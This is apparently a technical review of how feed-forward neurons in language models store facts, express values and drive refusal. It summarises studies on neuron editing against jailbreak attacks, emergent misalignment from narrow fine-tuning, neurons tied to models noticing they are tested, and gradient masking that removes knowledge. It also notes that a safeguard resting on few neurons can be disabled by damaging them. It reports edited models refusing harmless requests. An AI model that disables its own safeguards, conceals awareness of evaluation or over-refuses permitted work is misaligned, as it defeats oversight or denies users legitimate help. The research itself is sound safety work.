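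They then searched for a minimal route, a set of layers that the subject's stream must pass through to yield the answer. At skipped layers, they inserted activity from a prompt about a different subject, so that these layers couldn't pass on the right information. The routes had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, including the starting vector. A third of Llama's routes and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of facts in both models, the search also found a second route, which was usually longer and ended much deeper.

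Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds if it changes any step that recall needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not edit any facts, so this remains a hypothesis. They also don't know whether the models use the second routes when nobody intervenes. They always kept or skipped whole layers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of feed-forward blocks from those of attention.

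### Stages of processing

Recall is only one thing a model does with a text, and other researchers have described what each part of the network does on average over ordinary text.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Interfering with the first layer ruined predictions, while most middle layers could go missing or change places with little harm. From this and other measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed four stages:

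- Detokenisation combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens.
- Feature engineering builds features from the context. Probes improve rapidly here, but the stream gets little closer to the final prediction.
- Prediction ensembling, from about the middle of the model, turns these features into candidate next tokens. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common.
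- Residual sharpening removes what no longer helps. In the last layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them.

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy, and the largest model they studied had 6.9 billion parameters. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, May 2026) analyses eight newer models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and derives the boundaries from a single measurement.

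For each layer ℓ, they trained a "lens", an affine map that adjusts the stream x so that the model's own prediction matrix gives nearly the final prediction:

x̃ = (I + A_ℓ) x + b_ℓ

A singular value decomposition of A_ℓ ranks the directions of the stream by how strongly the map acts on them. The top k directions span a subspace, which the researchers take to be where the layer holds information about the next token. They compare the subspaces of adjacent layers by the average cosine of the angles between them:

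s_ℓ = (1/k) Σ cos θ_r, summed over r from 1 to k

The similarity s_ℓ is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In all eight models, the similarity rises, stays high and then falls. The two bends in this curve are the boundaries between the phases.

| Phase | Average share of layers | Similarity of adjacent layers | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Rises | The stream comes to vary in more independent directions |
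| 2 | 59% | Stays high | The number of directions is stable, and the lens's top word matches the final prediction more often |
| 3 | 21% | Falls | Layers add much larger vectors in fewer directions, and feed-forward outputs are larger than attention outputs |

In deeper models, most of the extra layers belong to the second phase, and the number of layers in the first and third changes little. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the first phase as collecting candidates for the next token, the second as selecting one of them, and the third as converting the selected token into a form the prediction matrix can use.

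The number of phases is partly built into the method, which looks for exactly one bend in each half of the curve. The evidence for three phases is that curves with a single hump fit the data well, with an R² above 0.9 for most models. The interpretation rests only on correlations, because the researchers didn't intervene in the models. The "candidates" in the first layers may also come partly from the lens, since a trained map could learn which words commonly follow the current token.

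The four stages only partly match the three phases. Lad and colleagues place an important change near the middle of the network, and so do Csordás and colleagues, based on the direction of block outputs in Llama 3.1 70B, but the three-phase account has no boundary there. In the early layers, Lad and colleagues found larger outputs from attention than from feed-forward blocks, whereas in the first phase of Qwen2.5 the feed-forward outputs are 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the attention outputs. The relative size of the two outputs therefore can't define an early stage in all models.

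### Why methods name different layers

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run to find places whose information is enough to recover the answer. Ablation damages a clean run to find what the answer depends on. The two methods can give opposite results even in a very simple model.

Suppose a model answers correctly if the subject's stream has a component of at least 1 along some direction, and layers 5 and 9 both write to that direction. If each adds 1, restoring either layer in a corrupted run recovers the correct answer, but removing either from a clean run doesn't change it. Both layers would then look important under tracing, but not under ablation. If each adds only 0.5, the model needs both layers to answer correctly, so only ablation would show that they matter. The second routes that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that the first case may be common.

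Ablating a block also changes what later blocks receive, as the comparison with MemoryLLM illustrated. Geva and colleagues distinguish blocking attention between two positions, which shows at which layers information moves between them, from tracing, which shows where the information is. The subject's residual stream may therefore contain a fact many layers before attention moves it to the last token.

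Probing finds where a property can be decoded, which can be earlier or later than where the model uses it. The result also depends on the probe. In the first phase described by Lombardo and colleagues, the trained lens's top word matches the model's final prediction at 20–35% of positions, while applying the prediction matrix directly to the same layers gives a match at about 1%. These layers already contain the information that the lens uses, but not yet in directions that the prediction matrix can decode.

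The layer where tracing finds the strongest effect can depend as much on token position as on method. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored feed-forward outputs at the last token of the prompt instead of at the subject. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strongest effect was in layer 44 of 48, far later than where tracing finds it at the subject. The two results concern different parts of recall, because the answer is available at the last token only after attention has moved it there.

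Lu and colleagues also found that restoring a whole feed-forward layer can hide differences inside it. A single expert accounted for about half the effect in Qwen's layer 44. In Mixtral, the expert they selected the same way did worse than others active in its layer, but the pair chosen by the router did better on average than other pairs.

Smaller experimental choices can also change the result. Tracing usually restores several adjacent layers at once, five in most of the experiments by Hase and colleagues, so a peak marks a range of layers rather than a single one. Hochman and colleagues, in their search for second routes, also tried giving skipped layers the subject's own earlier stream instead of activity from another subject. This moved the average endpoint in Llama from layer 13.9 to layer 17.7 but hardly changed the number of steps.

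## Changing a model's values by editing feed-forward neurons

Training fixes each neuron's output vector, so editing a neuron's activation in a finished model changes only how much of that vector the neuron adds. If an edit changes the activation of neuron k from m_k to m_k′, its immediate effect on the residual stream is

Δx = Σ (m_k′ − m_k) o_k, summed over the edited neurons

Scaling a neuron's output vector in the weights has the same effect as scaling its activation. Steering the residual stream also adds a vector, but this vector can point in any direction and often has the same size regardless of the text. Rescaling neurons can only add combinations of the chosen neurons' output vectors, and it adds nothing where those neurons are inactive. It could therefore be more precise, provided the chosen neurons correspond to the intended value.

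### Neurons found with opposite descriptions of a value

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons behind four groups of values described by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: openness to change, self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and self-enhancement (achievement and power). Their method, ValueLocate, uses 640 descriptions of people who hold a value or its opposite and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas.

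The model reads a description, an instruction to adopt it, and a question. For each neuron, the researchers add up the activations over all tokens of the input and count the neuron as active if the sum is positive. They then compute

δ = p⁺ − p⁻

where p⁺ is the share of prompts with the target description on which the neuron is active, and p⁻ is the same share for the opposite description. A neuron with a δ of at least 3 percentage points counts as supporting the value, and one with a δ of −3 points or less as opposing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer pass this threshold, and most of them are near layer 15 of 32.

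To strengthen a value, ValueLocate replaces each activation m with

- m (1 + γδ) in supporting neurons,
- min(0, m) in opposing neurons,
- m, unchanged, in all others.

It swaps the first two rules to weaken the value. The main tests use γ = 2, so a supporting neuron with a δ of 5 points becomes only 10% more active, while an opposing neuron loses all its positive activation. Silencing opposing neurons may therefore account for much of the effect, although raising γ also increased the scores.

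The formulas describe an ungated block, but all four models in the study (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B) have gated ones. If m is the activation of the gate alone, we can't tell from its sign whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, because that also depends on the sign of the neuron's other reading.

A language model rated how strongly the edited models' answers expressed the value, on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, Su and colleagues also edited neurons found by LPIP, QRNCA and CGVST, three general methods not designed for values. The table gives the ratings for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best of these three methods in each case.

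| Value group | Strengthened: ValueLocate | Strengthened: best other method | Weakened: ValueLocate | Weakened: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

ValueLocate scored highest at strengthening values in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and value group, tied in one and lost in one, but its margins were small compared with the total effect. Averaged over the four groups, editing ValueLocate's neurons moved Llama's rating between 1.89 and 4.38, while editing CGVST's moved it between 2.05 and 4.10. CGVST, which wasn't designed to find value neurons, thus achieved more than four fifths of ValueLocate's range. Several different sets of neurons can apparently change the ratings, but the choice still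 matters, because editing up to 50 random neurons had little effect, while editing 10 to 50 value neurons raised the ratings steadily.

Lowering the threshold edits more neurons and makes the answers express the value more strongly, but GPT-4o rates them as less clear and fluent. Su and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 points because text quality levels off there while the value ratings are still fairly high. They didn't test how the edits affect factual accuracy or reasoning.

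#### Value or instruction?

The prompts used to find the neurons tell the model to "fully immerse yourself in the value described". The same instruction appears with both the target description and its opposite, so a neuron that only helps the model follow it should have a δ near zero. A bigger problem is that the activation sum includes the descriptions' tokens, so a neuron that merely detects words about novelty or tradition could pass the threshold.

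The test prompts ask for the model's "authentic thoughts and emotions" and contain no description. The edits still change the answers, so the neurons do more than register a description in the prompt. But they may affect what the model talks about more than what it would choose. For example, a neuron that promotes talk of adventure would raise the rating for openness to change even if the model's advice stayed the same.

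Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found that values expressed with and without a prompt share some neurons. They also found that the component specific to prompted values makes the model more obedient to instructions, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. ValueLocate has no step that separates these components, so the neurons it selects probably include both.

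### From detecting harm to refusing

Refusal is narrower than a value such as benevolence and easier to measure, because one can check whether the model complied with a harmful request. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) propose in *From Detection to Refusal* that refusal depends on three kinds of component, which they looked for in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

- Harmful detection heads attend to the part of a request that makes it harmful. To find them, the researchers used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, and measured how much more attention the last token pays to that word in the harmful version.
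- Safety neurons carry the resulting signal and strengthen it.
- Refusal heads turn the signal into a refusal while the model writes its answer.

Both the safety neurons and the refusal heads were selected with a refusal direction d. This is the average residual stream during responses to the harmful prompts minus the average during responses to their neutral partners. Each neuron's score is

c_k = average of m_k (o_k · d) over responses to harmful prompts

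A neuron scores highly if it is active during refusals and its output vector points along d.

The division of labour between attention heads and neurons is partly a matter of definition. Chu and colleagues searched for detectors only among attention heads, reasoning that a neuron can't compare tokens. But a neuron can respond directly to a harmful word at its own position, or to information that attention has brought from earlier positions. Some neurons may therefore detect harm as well as pass the signal on.

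#### What ablation and patching show

The researchers removed up to 5% of attention heads or 3% of feed-forward neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. Removing detection heads reduced this contribution sharply, and removing safety neurons reduced it even more. Removing the same number of random components had little effect.

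They also swapped the detection heads' outputs between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of the six models, inserting the neutral outputs into the harmful run closed 20–35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap closed 39–71%. In Llama-3, the swaps closed only 1% and 18%, so most of the signal in that model must take another route. These results support a causal path from detection heads to refusal heads, but the swaps don't test whether that path runs through the safety neurons.

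#### Strengthening the three components

Chu and colleagues then doubled the output weights of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and multiplied the output weights of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. The table shows the average safety rate (the share of harmful requests that received a safe response) under an automated attack. The attack used the prompts that had worked best against the unedited models.

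| Components strengthened | Average safety rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42.2% |
| Detection heads | 65.8% |
| Refusal heads | 64.0% |
| Safety neurons | 72.2% |
| Both kinds of head | 75.2% |
| All three | 85.5% |

Neurons alone helped more than either kind of head alone. In a harder test, the researchers edited each model using its best combination of components, then generated new attack prompts against the edited model. They report that the safety rate rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7 percentage points. Averaging their results for individual models gives slightly different figures: a safety rate of 70.7% and an accuracy drop of 2.0 points.

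Some models lost much more than the average. Qwen2.5's accuracy on everyday physical reasoning fell from 79.2% to 71.6%, and Llama-2's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that look harmful. Mistral's refusal rate on such requests rose from 32% to 48%, though Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal. Strengthening the edit in Llama-3 by raising the neuron factor from 1.5 to 2 lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.1% to 55.5%, and also lowered its safety rate.

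The way the neurons were chosen explains part of the gain. Multiplying their output vectors by 1.5 adds half the sum of their scores c_k to the stream's component along d, before any knock-on effects. Because every selected neuron has a positive score, the edit must on average push responses to harmful prompts towards refusal. Random neurons don't share a direction in this way, so they are a weak control. The selection doesn't guarantee that later layers will turn the push into refusals or that most other abilities will survive, so those two results are more informative.

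The selection of neurons is fairly stable. When the researchers repeated it on random subsets containing 80% of the prompt pairs, the overlap between the resulting sets (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.72 to 0.91, depending on the model.

### Controlling false selections

A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that meet the selection criterion by chance. Suppose a neuron is active on half of all prompts regardless of the description. With 3,750 prompts on each side, about the number of questions ValueLocate has for each value group, its δ would still differ from zero by at least 3 percentage points about 1% of the time. That is more than the share of neurons the method selected. Most neurons probably vary less than this one, and the control with random neurons shows that the selected set has an effect as a whole,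 but some of the neurons in it may have been selected by chance.

In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem for safety neurons. They count the two readings of a gated neuron as separate units, which gives 1,060,864 units in Qwen2.5-7B. They compare each unit's activations on 200 harmful and 200 ordinary prompts using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. Even if no unit were related to harm, about 53,000 would pass the usual 5% significance level.

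The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which

p_(k) ≤ 0.05 k / M

and accepts every unit up to that position. Under the procedure's assumptions, on average at most 5% of the accepted units are false discoveries.

A false discovery here is a unit whose average activation doesn't really differ between the two sets of prompts. The sets also differ in topic and style, so a true discovery may have nothing to do with refusal. Zhao and colleagues note that almost every unit differs between the sets, so statistical significance alone can't narrow the choice much. A filter and a ranking narrow it further. The filter removes units that also respond strongly to ordinary exam questions, and the ranking keeps the 1,000 or 2,500 units that best separate harmful from ordinary prompts (more in the largest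 model).

Tripwire holds the selected units at their average activation on harmful prompts, which gives the model a constant signal that the request is harmful. One version does this only when a small classifier applied to the same units labels the request harmful. Another writes the change into the weights, so it is always on.

Zhao and colleagues tested the selection method against one based on a trained probe's weights, with both edits always on. In Qwen2.5-7B, editing Tripwire's 2,502 units reduced the attack success rate from 24.1% to 1.7%, while editing 9,664 units chosen by the probe reduced it to 2.6%. Both edits made the model refuse 12.5% of harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmless requests with Tripwire's edit than with the probe-based one, but it still refused 31.3%, so careful selection did not prevent serious side effects.

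### Neuron editing compared with residual-stream steering

#### Precision

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, compared the two approaches on Schwartz's ten basic values. Their method, NeVA, trains a probe for each value and takes its weights as a value direction w. In the middle layers, it selects the neurons whose output vectors have the largest cosines with w, positive or negative, usually 3% of each layer. With s for the cosine and β for the strength, the new activation is

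m′ = m (1 + sign(m) sign(s) β)

The change in activation is therefore β|m| sign(s), and its contribution along w is β|m| |o · w|, which is never negative. Editing a selected neuron thus pushes the residual stream towards the value whatever the sign of the neuron's activation, and the push is stronger the larger the activation's magnitude. This makes NeVA also a form of steering, with a steering vector that depends on the text.

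The main competing method, ConVA, adds the probe direction itself to the stream and adjusts its strength to each prompt. On 100 questions about achievement, 6% of unedited Llama-3-8B's answers favoured that value, compared with 28% under ConVA and 52% under NeVA. Editing random neurons left the results close to the unedited model's.

The judge counted any answer that weighed both sides as a failure, so the measure favors one-sided answers. One question was whether David should help a friend move if it meant missing a weekend away with his partner. Under ConVA, the model listed considerations for each choice, while under NeVA it began with "Of course!" and explained how to help. NeVA's answer could be seen as better control of a value or as a loss of balance, depending on what the user wants.

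Yang and colleagues also measured "value leakage", the unintended strengthening of other values. They divided the increase in an untargeted value by the increase the same method produced when targeting that value. The average ratio was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA, which they took as evidence that neuron editing isolates values better.

However, the ratio favours the stronger method. When achievement is the target, ConVA raises it by 22 points and NeVA by 46. If each method also raised achievement by 11 points while targeting another value, the ratio would be 0.50 for ConVA and 0.24 for NeVA, even though the side effect was the same size. NeVA's lower average therefore doesn't show that it disturbs other values less in absolute terms. A separate comparison, which doesn't divide by the targeted gain, found that more of NeVA's side effects stayed among related values.

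Other studies suggest that changing a few units can work better than steering with a whole vector, although their units are not feed-forward neurons in the sense used here. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results from rescaling at most 100 individual coordinates than from steering whole blocks. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) also got better results by changing fewer than 0.1% of the dimensions in attention heads. They found that the effects of changing different dimensions don't simply add up, so the best strength for one depends on which others are changed.

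#### Side effects

In Yang and colleagues' tests, editing neurons did not preserve general knowledge better than steering. Llama-3-8B scored 64.1% on MMLU with either NeVA or ConVA, compared with 65.7% unedited, and the two methods' scores differed by less than a percentage point in the other two models. Larger edits again reduced fluency more. Selecting 5% of neurons instead of 3% raised the success rate for the value "achievement" from 52% to 64%, but lowered the share of fluent answers from 98% to 93%.

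Neuron editing has a clearer advantage in Tripwire, where Zhao and colleagues compared it with RepE. RepE steers the residual stream along a direction computed from average differences in activations. The table gives averages over four models, using Tripwire's larger sets of units. MT-Bench scores the quality of answers to ordinary requests out of 10.

| Method | Attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
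|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.4% | 6.8 | 0% |
| RepE steering | 8.8% | 4.5 | 36.3% |
| Tripwire, always on | 0.8% | 5.6 | 19.1% |
| Tripwire, with classifier | 1.1% | 6.7 | 3.3% |

The always-on version of Tripwire is the fairer comparison with RepE, because the classifier leaves the model unedited on harmless requests and one could add it to steering too. Even without the classifier, Tripwire blocked more attacks and did less damage than RepE. But the gap between the two Tripwire versions shows that most of the method's apparent precision comes from deciding when to intervene.

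Editing neurons selected for one trait can also change another. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied neurons that are active when a model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the output of many of these neurons also has a component along the refusal direction, so editing them to reduce the mentions changed how often the model refused. Preserving that component undid about half of this side effect without bringing back the mentions.

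Steering has similar problems. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examined 67 behaviours in three models and found that side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour can change a second even if steering the second doesn't change the first. Many side effects could be predicted from the unsteered model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested steering methods on two Gemma-2 models and found none with a better overall balance between effect and side effects than prompting.

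Besides the choice between neurons and directions, it also matters which component is steered. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering either feed-forward outputs or the residual stream often made the text worse, while steering attention heads provided steadier control over whether the model gave in to a user's wrong opinion. That experiment steered whole feed-forward outputs, so it doesn't rule out better results with selected neurons.

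#### Robustness

Chu and colleagues compared weight scaling with steering, which adds their refusal direction to the residual stream. On attack prompts for three models, the average safety rate was 62% without a defence, 83% with steering and 98% with weight scaling. Steering did almost as well as weight scaling in Qwen3 (96% compared with 100%) but hardly helped Llama-3 (82%, up from 81%). The scaled components included attention heads, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from neurons. The comparison also leaves out side effects, and a different steering strength might have changed the outcome.

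Weight scaling helped more against some kinds of attack than others. Against an attack that uses persuasive conversation, it raised the average safety rate across all six models only from 39% to 57%. A safeguard that depends on a few neurons can also be disabled by damaging those neurons.

There is less evidence on how robust edits to broader values are. Yang and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, and targeted one value at a time. They expect that simply adding together edits for conflicting values could produce unstable results.

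## What training changes in feed-forward blocks, and how training can confine a trait to chosen neurons

Training can change neurons' input weights and output vectors, unlike rescaling neurons in a finished model. But ordinary training doesn't specify where in the model a new behaviour should go. It adjusts all the trainable weights to reduce the loss, so researchers have to find out afterwards which neurons produce the change.

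### Preference training against toxic text

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It minimises

−log sigmoid(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the preferred continuation's probability relative to the rejected one's.

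In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked out the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promote insults or swear words. After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

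The toxic output vectors were still there. All of the model's weights had barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 to their original values. But the toxic neurons were less active, because the residual stream reaching them had shifted away from their input weights. This shift came from many tiny changes to output vectors in earlier blocks.

In the layers just before a strongly toxic neuron, most of the changes to neurons' output vectors pointed opposite to the shift. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GELU, which gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training adds −v to its output vector, the stream gains 0.1v.

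After the training, multiplying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten brought toxicity back to 0.458 without worsening perplexity. These neurons can therefore still produce toxic text, but this doesn't show that quieting them made the model less toxic. Amplifying them this strongly could bring back toxicity even if DPO had worked mainly through other neurons.

#### How much the toxic neurons explain

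In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in four models. They ran each original model with its 256 most toxic neurons fixed at their average post-DPO activations. If DPO worked by quieting these neurons, fixing them this way should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
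|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect reproduced | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated every neuron's contribution to toxicity, m_k (o_k · t), where t is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. DPO lowered this contribution in 52–58% of neurons and raised it in the others. The increases cancelled much of the decrease, leaving a net reduction.

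They sorted the neurons with a lower contribution into four groups. The percentages are shares of these neurons, not of the reduction in toxicity.

| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
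| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

Patching all four groups together lowered toxicity about as much as DPO in Llama and Gemma, and more than DPO in the other two models. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO works through these groups.

Finding these four groups is less informative than it seems, because they cover every possible combination of signs. About half of the activations in the three larger models are negative, so changes unrelated to toxicity would also produce four groups of roughly equal size. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and how closely its output vector matched the toxicity direction. The patching test also keeps only the changes that lower toxicity, which helps explain how it can beat DPO.

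The evidence is stronger that the effect is spread across many neurons. In a test on the original models, the researchers changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that lowers toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less accurate.

Toxicity may also involve more than one direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, for swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7% of output vectors pointed towards at least one of them and away from another. A neuron can therefore reduce one kind of toxicity while increasing another.

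### Emergent misalignment from a rank-one change

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered and named it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They also showed that a rank-one change to the output matrix of a single feed-forward block is enough. Such a change replaces W_out with

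W_out + s b aᵀ

where b is a learned vector of length d, a is a learned vector of length d_ff, and s is a fixed scale. If h is the list of the block's activations, the block's output gains s (a · h) b. The change can therefore add only one direction, b, to the residual stream, in an amount that depends on which neurons are active. Equivalently, neuron k's output vector becomes o_k + s a_k b, so every neuron can take part.

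In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a and b together have 18,432 numbers, while the full matrix has 58.7 million. ROME's edits to single facts have the same form. ROME calculates the two vectors from one fact, while here they are trained on thousands of examples.

#### How often the models misbehave

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow bad examples gave misaligned answers 16.67–35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Models trained on good examples rarely gave such answers. These figures aren't specific to rank-one changes, whose rates may differ.

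Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a language model rate the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, the second threshold being there to exclude gibberish. The misalignment appeared again, but the effect of further training on it depended on a superficial property of the data.

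At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. The adapter's direction changed suddenly during the first round of bad advice, but unlike Turner and colleagues, Rao's team found no link between this change and the rate of misaligned answers.

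#### Why a sufficient place need not be the normal one

Suppose the layers after layer 20 produce villainous answers whenever the stream has a large component along a direction v. In ordinary use, attention heads in layer 5 might write v when a user asks for a story about a villain. A rank-one change in layer 20 with b = v could add the same component on harmless questions, even if that block had never written v before. The experiment would show that layer 20 can cause the behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally starts there.

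Two papers give evidence that training exploits something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified directions for a misaligned character before any harmful fine-tuning, and tested their role by intervening on them, with random directions as a control. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that fine-tuning strengthened features for role-play, sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers, although most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

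Restricting what training can change may affect the outcome. In Qwen2.5-32B, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that low-rank training on insecure code caused broad misalignment, while training all the weights on the same data did not. The resulting change in the model's representations had a cosine of 0.17 with the misalignment direction at rank one, and −0.10 with full training. A small adapter can therefore lead to a solution that unrestricted training would not have reached. This isn't a general rule, because full training has produced emergent misalignment with other models and datasets, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes.

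The best weights to change also depend on the goal. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained reasoning models to be safer without losing ability. Low-rank changes to the feed-forward blocks alone worked about as well as changing attention too. Within the blocks, changing only W_up gave the best balance of safety and ability. Changing only W_out did noticeably worse, although it was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

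### Choosing the neurons before training

Researchers can control the gradient, which determines how each weight changes to reduce the loss, instead of searching for a trait after training. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) altered the gradient's component along an "evil" direction at the output of every layer. Models trained on evil examples normally scored 90.0 for expressing the trait, but only 0.5 when the researchers forced this component to work against it. Forcing the component to favor the trait produced a score of 97.7 even on ordinary data. The same changes along a random direction had no effect.

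This method controls which way the model's representations move, but not which neurons do the work. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, controls where in the network the learning happens. In its simplest form, it replaces an activation h during training with

μ h + (1 − μ) stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals h, so the model's predictions don't change. If μ is 1, learning proceeds normally through this activation, and if μ is 0, no gradient flows back through it. The researchers choose μ separately for each neuron and each type of data.

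Cloud and colleagues remove a capability by adding neurons to some of the blocks, routing the gradients from relevant text to those neurons during training, and deleting the neurons afterwards. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised prediction error on all text, and more on general text than on virology. A brief round of further training reversed most of the increase on general text. Even after the model had also trained on two virology texts, its error on virology remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement reduced the virology increase only slightly, to 0.171, so the neurons had captured more than those words.

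Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. All neurons still take part in predictions, so neurons that have learned about viruses from labelled tokens also help with unlabelled text about viruses. Since that text is easier to predict, the other neurons have less to learn from it. In a smaller model, absorption made routing more effective than filtering at removing stories about forests when only some of them had labels. Routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of data routed.

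#### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a stricter version developed at Anthropic. It sets the gradients of the weights themselves to zero, because blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation protects the neuron's input weights but not its output vector, whose gradient doesn't pass through the activation. The method reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted topic and treats three kinds of data differently.

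| Training text | Used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Whole model | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other topics | Model without reserved weights | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All weights |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The second row prepares the model for this by making it practise without them.

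In their main test, they removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, even when those models' training data also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, and masking can confine part of it to the reserved neurons and heads. The model needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

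The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on data that included biology until the models matched an ordinary model on the subject. This took 92 million biology tokens after masking, the same as after the strict filter. A model that had learned biology and then undergone RMU, a method for unlearning after training, needed only 13 million.

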